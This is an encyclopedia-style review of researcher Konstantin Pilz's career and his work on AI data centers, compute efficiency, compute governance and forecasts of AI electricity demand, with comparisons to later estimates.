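# Konstantin Pilz: career and research on AI computing power

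## Education, posts and the route to compute research

Konstantin F. Pilz is a researcher who studies the chips, data centers and electricity that artificial intelligence depends on, and how governments could use them to monitor or restrain AI development. Pilz earned a first degree in biology at Leipzig University, moved into AI policy, entered a master's program in security studies at Georgetown University in Washington, and by February 2025 was a research assistant at RAND, an American policy research institute. Pilz's first publication, a survey of the data center industry, appeared in July 2023. Pilz wrote most of the publications with Lennart Heim, who was already writing about the same questions when Pilz took them up.

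### Basic terms

Compute means the computing resources that developers use to train or run AI models. Training is the long calculation that sets a model's internal numbers, and inference is running the finished model for users.

An AI chip is a processor that accelerates these workloads, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) set four conditions for counting a chip as an AI chip if it was missing from an existing hardware dataset: it must support the low-precision number formats common in AI training, contain circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices (the grids of numbers behind most of a neural network's arithmetic), have very fast memory, and have been used to train at least one notable model.

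Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a chip or system performs each second. A FLOP/s figure is hard to interpret without the number format, because AI chips perform more operations per second on 16-bit numbers than on the more precise 32-bit ones. Pilz and colleagues calculate a system's maximum speed by adding up the advertised maximums of all its chips. For Colossus, the AI company xAI's system of 200,000 Nvidia chips, the sum is 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or about 10^15 (a million billion) per chip. Training runs are slower than this maximum because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

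A data center is an industrial facility that houses, powers and cools large numbers of computers. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, divide it into the computer hardware and the supporting infrastructure: power supply, cooling, network connections, backup and security. A group of computers joined by very fast links forms a compute cluster, and one data center may hold several. Many data centers have little to do with AI and are used for banking, messages and video. Pilz and Heim proposed the term "AI supercomputer" for the largest clusters, those that could train a system like OpenAI's GPT-4. Pilz thought it "reasonably likely" that he would later change his mind about one or more of these terms. The 2025 paper replaced the comparison with GPT-4 with a numerical threshold that rises as the leading systems grow.

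The megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a facility uses electricity. One megawatt supplies roughly 1,000 American households, and 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt (GW), is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Compute researchers use power capacity as a proxy for hardware performance, which data center operators rarely publish. In 2023 an Nvidia server with eight H100 chips had a power capacity of 10.2 kilowatts, so one megawatt of such servers held about 784 chips. Pilz and Heim warn that the proxy is rough because each new generation of hardware does more work for the same energy, and different data centers run hardware of different ages.

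Compute governance is the use of chips and data centers to observe, steer or restrict AI development. Governments were already doing this when the field got its standard reference, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out that a state governs AI through its hardware when it invests in domestic computing capacity or controls the flow of compute to other countries. Pilz is one of the paper's nineteen authors.

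### From Leipzig to Georgetown

The main source for Pilz's early career is *Konstantin Pilz*, a short staff profile from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown. According to the profile, Pilz earned a B.Sc. in Biology from Leipzig University, then worked on the governance of AI hardware infrastructure as a research assistant at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford before joining CSET. The profile gives no dates for the degree or either job.

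CSET does not explain why Pilz, a biologist, turned to AI hardware, and no explanation by Pilz has been found.

The published rationale for Pilz's first large project on the subject is the nearest thing to a statement of purpose from this period. Pilz and Heim start from the premise that AI systems need compute, and that more powerful hardware has arguably been the main driver of recent progress. Developers train and run large models almost exclusively in data centers, so an outsider who knows what the data centers contain can estimate what different developers are capable of. Rules for data centers could also govern the training of large models, which they call "the process most concerning from an AI safety perspective". The industry's growth limits how fast AI can spread through the economy, so forecasting that growth helps forecast AI's spread. This rationale explains an interest in data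 centers, but not how someone with a biology degree came to care about AI safety.

According to the same report, Pilz spent about 400 hours studying data centers, half of them writing the report. Pilz also talked to people in the industry and attended an industry conference in March 2023, which is the earliest dated record of Pilz's compute research. The report is broad because Pilz covered many topics without spending long on any of them, which may have been a sensible approach for a newcomer with no engineering degree. Pilz also drew on an unfinished 200-hour project by a consultant, William Hodkins.

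The report's cover is dated July 2023 and gives a personal email address for Pilz, but no employer. The project may well have been part of Pilz's GovAI post, since Heim was at GovAI in those years and the topic matches Pilz's work there, but the documents do not establish this.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), on the falling cost of training AI models, is the first paper to list Pilz's affiliation as Georgetown. It first went online in November 2023, but authors can revise such papers after posting them, including their affiliations. A more cautious date for the affiliation is therefore 14 February 2024, the cover date of the governance paper by Sastry and colleagues, which also lists Pilz at Georgetown.

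At Georgetown, Pilz studied for an MA in Security Studies and worked as a graduate research assistant at CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, which publishes data and tools on new technologies. CSET describes his interests at the time as data centers and the AI supercomputers in them, along with the spread of dangerous AI capabilities and how society can prepare for it. One of the two 2023 papers covers the first subject, and the other covers the second. CSET now lists Pilz among the observatory's alumni.

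### RAND, Epoch AI and the present post

By February 2025 Pilz was at RAND. The author page *Konstantin F. Pilz* on Just Security, a law and security policy site, describes Pilz as a research assistant at RAND and a candidate for the Georgetown MA. The only article on the page is an essay with Heim on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, dated 3 February 2025. RAND also gave this affiliation in its newsletter, where it recommended the essay as the work of "RAND's Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim".

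RAND released two further publications in these months. One, a report on the electricity demand of AI data centers, is listed in the references of *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The other, *Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production* by Mahmood, Byrd and colleagues (2025), responds to a US government request for comments on a national AI plan. RAND published it as a working paper on 26 March 2025.

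Pilz's listed affiliation changes again a month later, in the April 2025 study of AI supercomputers, which gives only Georgetown and a Georgetown email address. This probably reflects a choice about which institution to publish under, not a departure from RAND. The author page describes Pilz as working for RAND while studying at Georgetown, and a RAND publication from June also suggests that Pilz was still at RAND.

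Pilz collaborated on the supercomputer study with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI development. Epoch hosts the study's dataset and published a web version of the paper by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, which introduces Pilz as a "guest author". Pilz was not on Epoch's staff and, on this evidence, was never employed there. Among the co-authors, Robi Rahman had managed Epoch's database of models and hardware, James Sanders was a data analyst there, and Heim was a former Epoch researcher.

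The latest dated evidence of a post is *Full Stack* (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a RAND paper of 26 June 2025 on China's industrial policy for AI, with Pilz as the last of five authors. In a newsletter the next day, the lead author, Kyle Chan, called the others a "team of researchers at the RAND Corporation", so Pilz was very likely still at RAND in the summer of 2025. That was about seventeen months ago, long enough for a research assistant to have moved on, so it does not establish what Pilz is doing at the end of 2026.

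It is also unclear whether Pilz has completed the master's degree. CSET and Just Security both call Pilz a candidate for it, which is the latest status on record. Pilz had enrolled by the winter of 2023–24, so there has been ample time to finish.

### The work with Lennart Heim

Heim has a background in computer engineering, co-founded Epoch AI, and researched compute at GovAI before moving to RAND. He was already speaking publicly about compute when the data center survey came out. A month earlier, Wiblin and Harris (2023) had published a long interview with him, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, on topics including chip export restrictions and the weaknesses of compute as a target for policy.

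Heim began as Pilz's mentor and later worked with him more as an equal. In the acknowledgements of *Compute at Scale*, Pilz thanks Heim for guidance from the very beginning, help with scoping the questions and deciding what to look into, and several rounds of detailed feedback. Both names are on the cover, but the text is in the first person singular, so Heim probably shaped the questions while Pilz did most of the research and writing. The paper about training costs, published a few months later, credits the two with equal contributions and lists both as contacts. The 2025 supercomputer study lists Pilz as first and corresponding author and Heim as the last of four authors. Author order is only a rough guide to people's roles, but here it fits the rest of the record, in which Pilz went from needing help with scoping a project to leading one within two years.

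The joint works, in order of date:

- *Compute at Scale*, July 2023
- *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, November 2023
- *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, February 2024
- *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, early 2025
- *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*, 3 February 2025
- *Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production*, 26 March 2025
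- *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, April 2025

Pilz is listed tenth of nineteen authors on the governance paper and fourth of five on the energy comment, so neither is a reliable guide to Pilz's own views. Pilz is first author of the other five, but Heim helped shape the questions and framing of all but one, which makes it hard to separate their views. The exception is the June 2025 paper on Chinese industrial policy, which Pilz wrote with four colleagues and without Heim.

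## Papers of 2023 and 2024 on data centers and falling training costs

### The data center survey

*Compute at Scale* describes both the equipment that keeps thousands of servers running and the industry around it. Transformers lower the high voltage of grid electricity to a level that servers can use. If the grid fails, batteries supply power for a few minutes until diesel generators start. The servers use 70–90% of the electricity and turn it into heat, and most of the rest powers the cooling, which uses air, water or non-conductive fluids. Servers also need fast connections to one another and to the internet. An industry expert told Pilz that in an AI cluster the networking equipment can cost almost as much as the computers. Fences, biometric scanners and guards protect the site, and the most cautious operators duplicate every power, cooling and network system.

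Pilz and Heim estimated that this infrastructure costs $5–15 million per megawatt. Nvidia H100 servers that draw one megawatt cost about $32 million at 2023 prices, so the computers in an AI data center cost two to six times as much as the facility that houses them.

The survey's main estimate, about 500 data centers above 10 MW, relies heavily on guesswork. Pilz started from the large sites that four American companies reported (17 for Meta, 24 for Google, 29 for Amazon and 14 for Microsoft) and judged that at least 80% of them exceeded 100 MW, which gives 67. Pilz then assumed that China had half as many, allowed for other companies, and estimated that there were 140 sites above 100 MW, with a 70% confidence interval of 110 to 225. As a check, Pilz calculated an upper limit from the industry's total consumption of about 45,000 MW. If sites above 100 MW used at most half of that, and the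 average one had a capacity of 200 MW and ran at 50%, there could be no more than 225.

The estimate of about 400 sites between 10 and 100 MW is less well supported. Pilz derived it from the figure of 140 without showing how, and an industry expert confirmed only the order of magnitude. The stated range for both groups together is 335 to 1,325, so "about 500" is near the bottom.

The industry's value of about $250 billion comes from market research firms, whose estimates ranged from $206 billion to $321 billion, excluding chip production. Pilz relayed industry experts' warning that such data are often unreliable. The survey's revenue figures for the United States ($95 billion, or 30%), Europe ($79 billion) and China ($64 billion) seem to be based on the $321 billion estimate, since $95 billion is 38% of $250 billion. Pilz put the United States' share of sites at roughly a third, Europe's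 at 25% and China's at 20%. Most sources ranked the United Kingdom and Germany above China, but Pilz suspected that many Chinese sites go unreported.

In 2023 analysts valued the market for AI infrastructure at about $30 billion and expected it to pass $100 billion within five years. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the expected AI investment of the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for 2026 alone, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. Market value and yearly investment are different quantities, but the analysts' estimates were clearly far too low.

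Pilz thought that global data center capacity was unlikely to grow by more than 40% a year even if demand for AI exploded, because spare grid capacity was scarce and construction depends on many specialized parts. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a listing of the group's recent findings, reports that AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. That figure measures calculations on AI chips, whereas Pilz was forecasting the size of the whole industry's facilities, so they could both be right.

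The survey's most useful finding for AI governance was probably that a few companies provided most cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the market, and AI developers were moving onto their clouds because large clusters are hard to set up and maintain. A government that wanted to know who could train a large model would therefore need to ask only a handful of firms. But the public data Pilz could use came mainly from smaller companies and from colocation providers, which rent out space for other people's servers, so the survey is weakest on the sites a regulator would care about most.

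### The compute efficiency model

Monitoring large data centers is less useful if developers can soon train the same models without them. Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown addressed this problem in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They first posted the paper in 2023 and published it in April 2025 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference.

The model has two steps. A developer invests *i* dollars in training compute. Hardware price performance, *f_h*, converts the dollars into a budget of *b* operations:

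b = f_h(i)

Algorithmic efficiency, *f_a*, converts the budget into performance *p*:

p = f_a(b)

Putting the first equation into the second gives performance as a function of money:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

This combined function is compute efficiency. Chips do more computation per dollar and algorithms need fewer operations, so the same investment buys more performance each year. Pilz and colleagues use "performance" to mean a direct technical measure, such as a language model's error in predicting the next word. They distinguish it from capabilities, the real-world tasks a model can do, which are harder to predict and may appear abruptly as performance rises.

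Rising compute efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, gets a better model for the same money. Because both effects come from the same gain in efficiency, cheaper training does not by itself let small developers overtake large ones.

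The idea came from a 2020 paper by Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe, which described an access effect and a performance effect for data efficiency, the amount of training data that a given performance requires. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that this paper introduced many of the ideas in theirs. They extended the argument to money spent on compute and worked out what it means for policy.

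They illustrate it with three kinds of developer: a large compute investor trying to build the best model in the world, a secondary actor such as a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or academic group with very little money. A model gains Capability X once it passes a certain level of performance, which no developer can reach at first. As efficiency rises, the large investor reaches it, then the secondary actor, and finally the individual or academic group. By then the large investor is well past that level and may have found a more dangerous Capability Y.

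The paper's rates allow a rough estimate of how long this takes. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, a factor of 1.41 a year. The compute needed to classify images in the ImageNet dataset with 93% accuracy halved every nine months, a factor of 2.52 a year. Together, these cut the cost of training a model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At that rate, a developer with $10 million can match what $100 million bought at the start after log(10)/log(3.6), or about 1.8 years. By then, a rival who still has $100 million can train a model that would have cost $1 billion at the start. If neither budget changes, the poorer developer stays about 1.8 years behind.

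The nine-month rate comes from image classification, and according to the paper, little analysis existed for other fields. In its one example from language models, OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. That two-year gap is close to the 1.8 years above, but it is a single case and relies on a company's claim about its own product.

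Later estimates for language models mostly show faster progress and are much less certain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, quote an earlier finding that algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, so it comes closest of these to measuring the access effect directly. The table combines each estimate with the same hardware trend.

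| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to close a tenfold budget gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues (images) | 2.5× | 1.8 years |
| Earlier study quoted by Gundlach and colleagues | 2.8× | 1.7 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 10 months |
| Epoch AI, 80% interval | 2× to 50× | 2.2 years to 6 months |
| MIRI | 60× | 6 months |

Epoch AI warns that estimates like MIRI's are often based on a few models per capability level and are sometimes absurdly high. Still, the lag for language models may well be under a year.

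The length of this lag matters for the policy conclusions. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz define this "critical period" as the time between a large developer's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to many others. They want governments to concentrate oversight on large developers, which will usually find such capabilities first, for instance by requiring them to test for dangerous capabilities and report the results. Cloud companies could check who their largest customers are and shut down models that are causing harm.

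All of this only gives governments time, and they would have to use the critical period to prepare for a world in which many people have the capability. They could support defensive tools built on the leaders' stronger models, or control other things an attacker needs, such as synthetic DNA. If a capability favors attackers so heavily that defense fails, the authors think governments may have to slow its spread, including by limiting access to compute. They also point out that if the leading developers agreed to pause, the access effect would keep increasing the number of actors who have to join.

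### Testing the model's assumptions

Pilz and colleagues simplified the basic model by assuming that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from efficiency improvements, and that developers have only the models they train themselves. They discuss these assumptions in the paper, along with performance ceilings and data shortages.

Constant budgets are the least realistic assumption. According to the paper, large developers have been doubling their spending on training every two years, which widens their lead. The paper's own example suggests much faster growth, from $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported $100 million at most for GPT-4 in 2023. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was quadrupling every year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI, although this includes the cost of serving users. If a leader starts with a tenfold advantage and triples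 its training budget every year while a rival's stays flat, the gap is ninetyfold after two years. At the paper's rates, the rival's lag would grow from 1.8 to 3.5 years.

Pilz and his co-authors also concede that improvements do not reach everyone equally. Leading developers hire the best researchers, design their own chips and increasingly keep their methods secret. OpenAI published details of the architecture and data behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4.

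Newer research suggests that the inequality may persist even when everyone knows about an improvement, because some improvements help larger training runs more. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers, the network design behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, the researchers estimate that efficiency has increased 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scale. In very small training runs, the gain over the whole period may be only about twentyfold.

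This is consistent with the equations, which require only that a given budget buys more than it used to. But it undermines the worked example, which applies the same rate to richer and poorer developers. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the poorer developer improves more slowly and can fall further behind even with constant budgets.

There are good reasons to doubt these conclusions, though. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, while the conclusions extend to 10^23, a hundred thousand times more. The experiments also leave out improvements in training data, which may account for most of the progress. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares changes in model design since GPT-2 with changes in publicly available training data. It finds that better data explains most of the progress from 2019 to 2024, on what it calls a naive reading.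 Anyone can download a public dataset, so such progress should spread more evenly than progress that depends on scale.

Small developers still benefit from some improvements. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without several well-known improvements. Those they had classed as independent of scale together cut the compute needed by up to 3.5 times, while the scale-dependent ones made the smallest models worse. They conclude that hardware restrictions can slow progress but cannot stop it.

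The simplifying assumption that developers have only their own models is most clearly wrong when a company publishes a model's weights, the internal numbers set during training. Anyone can then run the model without paying to train it. Pilz and colleagues call this kind of spread irreversible and would prefer that developers give access to selected researchers. They also mention paid online access and theft as other ways to gain access to models. They do not discuss distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which has become an important way to catch up.

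Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models. Invention seems to favor the leaders, who have the compute to run more experiments. Copying helps both leaders and followers. Only distillation clearly helps the followers more, and the author tentatively guesses that it makes a tenfold disadvantage several times smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

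Distillation also works less well as models get smaller. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights, scored 97.3% on a mathematics test and 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science. A version distilled into a model of 1.5 billion parameters still scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science. A high score on one test is therefore weak evidence that a small model has caught up in general. Epoch AI finds that models with published weights have trailed the leaders by a roughly constant interval. This is about what the simple model predicts, even though it leaves out some of the ways followers can catch up.

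Performance ceilings are the main exception the authors allow to the leaders' advantage. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer brings useful gains on that task and everyone else catches up. The authors add that leaders may still keep their customers, for instance by building AI into products people already use, and that even a tiny advantage can be worth a lot in contests such as trading or lawsuits.

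Some harmful uses may already be close to such a ceiling, since a scam only has to be good enough to fool its victim. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) collected test scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for an average score of 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri also estimated that ten Nvidia V100s, old chips sold second-hand on eBay, would be enough to run any one of a set of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns modeled on real cases. Puri cautions that test scores can mislead and that nobody has fully proved that models this small can carry out the campaigns. Pilz and colleagues recommend watching large developers for the most severe risks. That conclusion still holds, because these campaigns are a different kind of harm, but such oversight will mostly miss them.

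Pilz and colleagues cited a forecast that developers could run out of high-quality text by 2026, but replied that better algorithms also reduce the data needed. Developers have since turned to heavily processed and artificially generated text, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) also concludes that data limits will slow AI progress without stopping it. Data has thus turned out to be more of an expense than a hard limit. This is a problem for a model that counts only spending on compute as investment, because a follower may have to pay for data as well.

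### Governing AI through its hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* sets out the wider case for using compute as a policy tool. Sastry and colleagues argue that it is easier to control than the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms, which people can copy at almost no cost. They give four reasons:

- **Detectability:** large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of power, so they are hard to hide.
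- **Excludability:** chips are physical objects, so a seller or a government can keep them from someone.
- **Quantifiability:** computing power is easy to measure and report.
- **Supply chain concentration:** a few companies dominate key steps in making AI chips.

Governments could use this control to see what developers are doing, for example through an international registry of AI chips or a duty to report large training runs. They could also influence who gets compute, by directing it to beneficial projects or to countries and groups that have little. And they could enforce rules, for instance with chips that physically cannot join very large clusters, or a system that requires several parties to approve a risky training run. Some of the paper's ideas are already in pilot projects, while others need basic research first. The authors present them as illustrations and disagree about which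 would be desirable.

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" warns that monitoring could expose personal data and commercial secrets, and that control over compute could concentrate power in the hands of whoever holds it. Companies and countries also have an incentive to smuggle chips or develop their own. The paper's suggested safeguards include leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone, developing monitoring methods that protect privacy, and regularly reviewing which technologies need controls.

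Pilz is not among the paper's eight primary authors, and the contribution note does not specify who supplied which ideas. Pilz's work appears most clearly where the paper cites the compute efficiency paper to support the point that better algorithms raise capabilities without extra investment.

Falling training costs are also a problem for compute governance, and Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic and hardware progress among the things that could make it less effective. As training gets cheaper, a rule that covers only very large training runs will miss a growing number of capable models. Lowering the threshold may not help much. Puri found that ordinary work such as transcribing calls or predicting protein structures takes more computing than the harmful campaigns in the study, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would stop the ordinary work too. However, if the biggest algorithmic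 gains appear only in very large training runs, as the scale-dependence results suggest, restricting compute would also slow the algorithmic progress that threatens to make the restrictions obsolete.

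## Work of early 2025 on electricity demand and DeepSeek

### The power forecast

In January 2025 RAND published *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, in which Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Heim estimated how much power AI data centers would need if the supply of AI chips kept growing exponentially. According to RAND's newsletter, they would need 10 GW of additional capacity in 2025 alone, more than Utah's total capacity, and 68 GW altogether by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. All the world's data centers had a capacity of 88 GW in 2022, according to the key findings reprinted in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*.

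EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study from an American electricity research institute, describes how the authors based their estimate on chips rather than on utilities' construction plans. The authors put the power capacity of AI data centers at 10.7 GW at the beginning of 2025. A second estimate gives nearly the same figure. All data centers used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2024, an average of 47 GW, and AI servers accounted for about 15% of that, or 7 GW. If the servers run at 70% of their capacity on average, that capacity is about 10 GW. For growth, the authors used 70% a year, the middle of the 30% to 100% range that Sevilla and colleagues estimated in 2024 for the expansion of AI chip production.

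EPRI applied the same 70% to a base of 10 GW and got only 140 GW by 2030, less than half of RAND's figure. The likely reason is that EPRI let total capacity grow by 70% a year, whereas chip production determines how much capacity is *added* each year. If additions start at 10 GW in 2025 and grow by 70% annually, the totals are:

end of 2027: 10.7 + 10 + 17 + 28.9 = 66.6 GW

end of 2030: 66.6 + 49.1 + 83.5 + 142 = 341.2 GW

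Both are within 5% of the published numbers, so the published calculation was probably similar. The dates also matter, because EPRI's calculation stops at the start of 2030, when the total here is still about 199 GW.

A forecast built this way assumes each new chip draws about as much power as the last. Better energy efficiency therefore doesn't lower the forecast, since a more efficient chip does more work with the same electricity. If anything, the assumption is a little low, since EPRI puts Nvidia's H100 at about 1,500 watts and its successor, the B200, at close to 2,000.

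*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (McGeady, Majkut and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Washington policy institute CSIS, presents RAND's forecast alongside several others. The table combines some of these forecasts with EPRI's alternatives.

| Forecast | Coverage | Capacity by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz, Mahmood and Heim | AI, worldwide | 327 GW |
| EPRI, from chip production | AI, worldwide | 140 GW |
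| EPRI, from the trend in installed chips | AI, worldwide | 120 GW |
| EPRI, if investment grows 40% a year | AI, worldwide | 100 GW |
| EPRI, if investment grows 5% a year | AI, worldwide | 60 GW |
| McKinsey, quoted by McGeady and colleagues | All data centers, worldwide | 171–219 GW |
| McGeady and colleagues | AI, United States | 84 GW |

RAND's figure for AI alone is about 50% above the top of McKinsey's range for every kind of data center.

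### The forecast after two years

The calculation above implies about 21 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025, the same total that ITU gives, and about 38 GW at the end of 2026. Nobody measures this capacity directly, but electricity use provides a rough check. The research firm Gartner, quoted in Joule Post's *How Much Energy Does an AI Data Center Use?* (2026), estimates that AI servers used 95 TWh in 2025 and will use 175 TWh in 2026. At 70% utilization, that corresponds to average capacities of 15.5 GW and 28.5 GW, close to the forecast's averages of 15.7 GW and 29.2 GW.

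The match is surprisingly good, but it depends on the assumed 70%, and other estimates fall on both sides of the forecast. The market research firm TrendForce puts global data center demand in 2026 at 161 GW, according to Yicai's *机构：预估2026年全球数据中心电力需求容量将达161GW，年增约31%* (2026). AI servers make up 33.4% of that, or 54 GW, which is well above the forecast. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found slower growth. Consumption at AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026), whereas the forecast has capacity roughly doubling that year. On balance, the forecast has held up well so far.

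The 2030 figure is much harder to believe. The IEA expects AI-focused consumption to triple between 2025 and 2030, while the forecast requires capacity to grow more than fifteenfold. Running at 70% of capacity, 327 GW would use about 2,000 TWh a year, twice what the IEA projects for all data centers. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports on a newer IEA study of 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) puts growth in leading AI operators' electricity use at only 13–17% a year, although this includes their non-AI computing.

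However, forecasters have often had to raise cautious estimates. James (2026) reports in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, now expects American data centers to need 194 GW by 2035. That is about 2.5 times what the firm projected 15 months earlier. But if the United States hosts half of the world's AI capacity, as EPRI assumes, RAND's forecast implies that American AI alone will need more than 160 GW five years sooner.

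Money is probably the bigger obstacle. EPRI calculates that $371 billion of AI investment buys about 10 GW of capacity, and expects the power per dollar to stay similar as chips improve. Epoch AI reports that AI capital spending is now close to $1 trillion a year, which at that price buys about 27 GW, nearly the 29 GW that the forecast requires in 2027. The 142 GW added in 2030 would cost over $5 trillion, so annual spending would have to grow more than fivefold by then. Sevilla and colleagues had estimated how fast manufacturers could expand production, but that is little evidence that anyone will pay for it all.

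Pilz, Mahmood and Heim state the condition in their title, and 327 GW is best read as the projection if growth doesn't slow. Their method avoids an error in many American forecasts. London Economics International (2025), a consultancy working for an environmental law group, points out that developers ask several utilities for a grid connection for the same facility, so adding up requests counts some data centers more than once. CIO Dive reports the consultancy's finding that meeting projected US demand would take 90% of the global chip supply through 2030, which the consultancy called "unrealistic". A forecast that starts from the chip supply cannot exceed it in this way, although it can overestimate how fast that supply will grow.

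### Whether the United States can supply the power

Pilz and his coauthors argued that American companies might build data centers abroad if they could not get power at home. Grid connections took four to seven years in key regions like Virginia. New transmission lines needed permits from several states and met local opposition, and permits for data centers' backup generators were also hard to get. Companies were already looking at countries with more available power and faster permitting. The authors thought such a move could reduce the United States' lead in compute and give the host countries economic and military advantages. They also expected sophisticated cyberattacks on data centers that host advanced models, and considered the danger greater abroad, where American oversight is limited.

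McGeady and colleagues also found long delays, with waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, and reported that large cloud companies could not get enough electricity for the chips they already had. It is less clear that these delays drive companies out of the United States. The best example is a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, listed by Epoch AI, which the Emirati company G42 will build and operate in partnership with several US companies. Because a local company is building it, foreign capital may explain the choice of location as well as power does. Developers that care more about speed than the price of electricity can also avoid the wait without leaving the United States. When xAI faced a long wait for grid power in Memphis, it rented mobile gas generators, which cost far more to run than a large power plant.

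The January report called for more research into the bottlenecks and suggested simpler permitting as a possible remedy. Two months later, Pilz and Heim joined Mahmood and colleagues in sending the government a comment on its planned AI action plan. They listed the federal actions they considered most urgent for expanding energy capacity, and presented more energy as a way to accelerate AI progress and keep the United States competitive. In their 2023 survey, Pilz and Heim had instead emphasized safety, describing the training of large models as the main concern. Faster AI progress and safety are compatible aims if domestic data centers are easier to oversee, which is roughly what the January report argued.

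Other RAND researchers later warned, in September 2025, that AI's needs alone might exceed the American grid's net available capacity by 2030 (RAND, 2025). They estimated that delaying half of the scheduled power plant retirements would keep 22 GW available, and that adding batteries to wind and solar farms could provide up to 30 GW. Raising the completion rate of planned projects by five percentage points would add another 26 GW.

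RAND's estimate of total new supply, as TechRepublic reports it, starts from plans for 300 GW by 2030, about half for the grid and half "behind the meter", meaning on the customer's own site. After allowing for unfinished projects, plant retirements and reliability, RAND counts only 82 GW as available: 33 GW from the grid and 49 GW on site. The reduction is so large partly because grid planners discount sources that may not produce at peak demand. According to McGeady and colleagues, PJM, the largest American grid operator, counts 95% of a nuclear plant's capacity and 78% of a gas plant's, but only 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar.

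Whether 82 GW is enough depends on which demand forecast is right. If other users needed none of it, it would cover the roughly 50 GW that EPRI expects for American AI in 2030, or nearly all of the 84 GW in the CSIS paper. It is only about half of what the January forecast implies. Regions can also run short even when the national total is sufficient. RAND found most of the planned grid additions in Texas, while some other regions may lose capacity as old plants close. However, RAND assumed that data centers cannot reduce their consumption when the grid is under stress, and some probably can.

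RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates how much more reform could add. The researchers narrowed 66 barriers to 17 that the federal government could help remove by 2030:

- Faster permitting could add 16–54 GW.
- Better rules for connecting plants to the grid could add 65–130 GW, for example by letting new plants use spare connection capacity at existing sites.
- Technology that gets more out of existing transmission lines could add up to about 7 GW.
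- Backup and on-site generation could add 11–106 GW.

The total of 92–297 GW is the sum of the four ranges, but the researchers stress that the reforms depend on one another, since a quick permit does little for a plant still waiting for a grid connection. Reaching the upper end would require every reform to succeed at once in barely four years.

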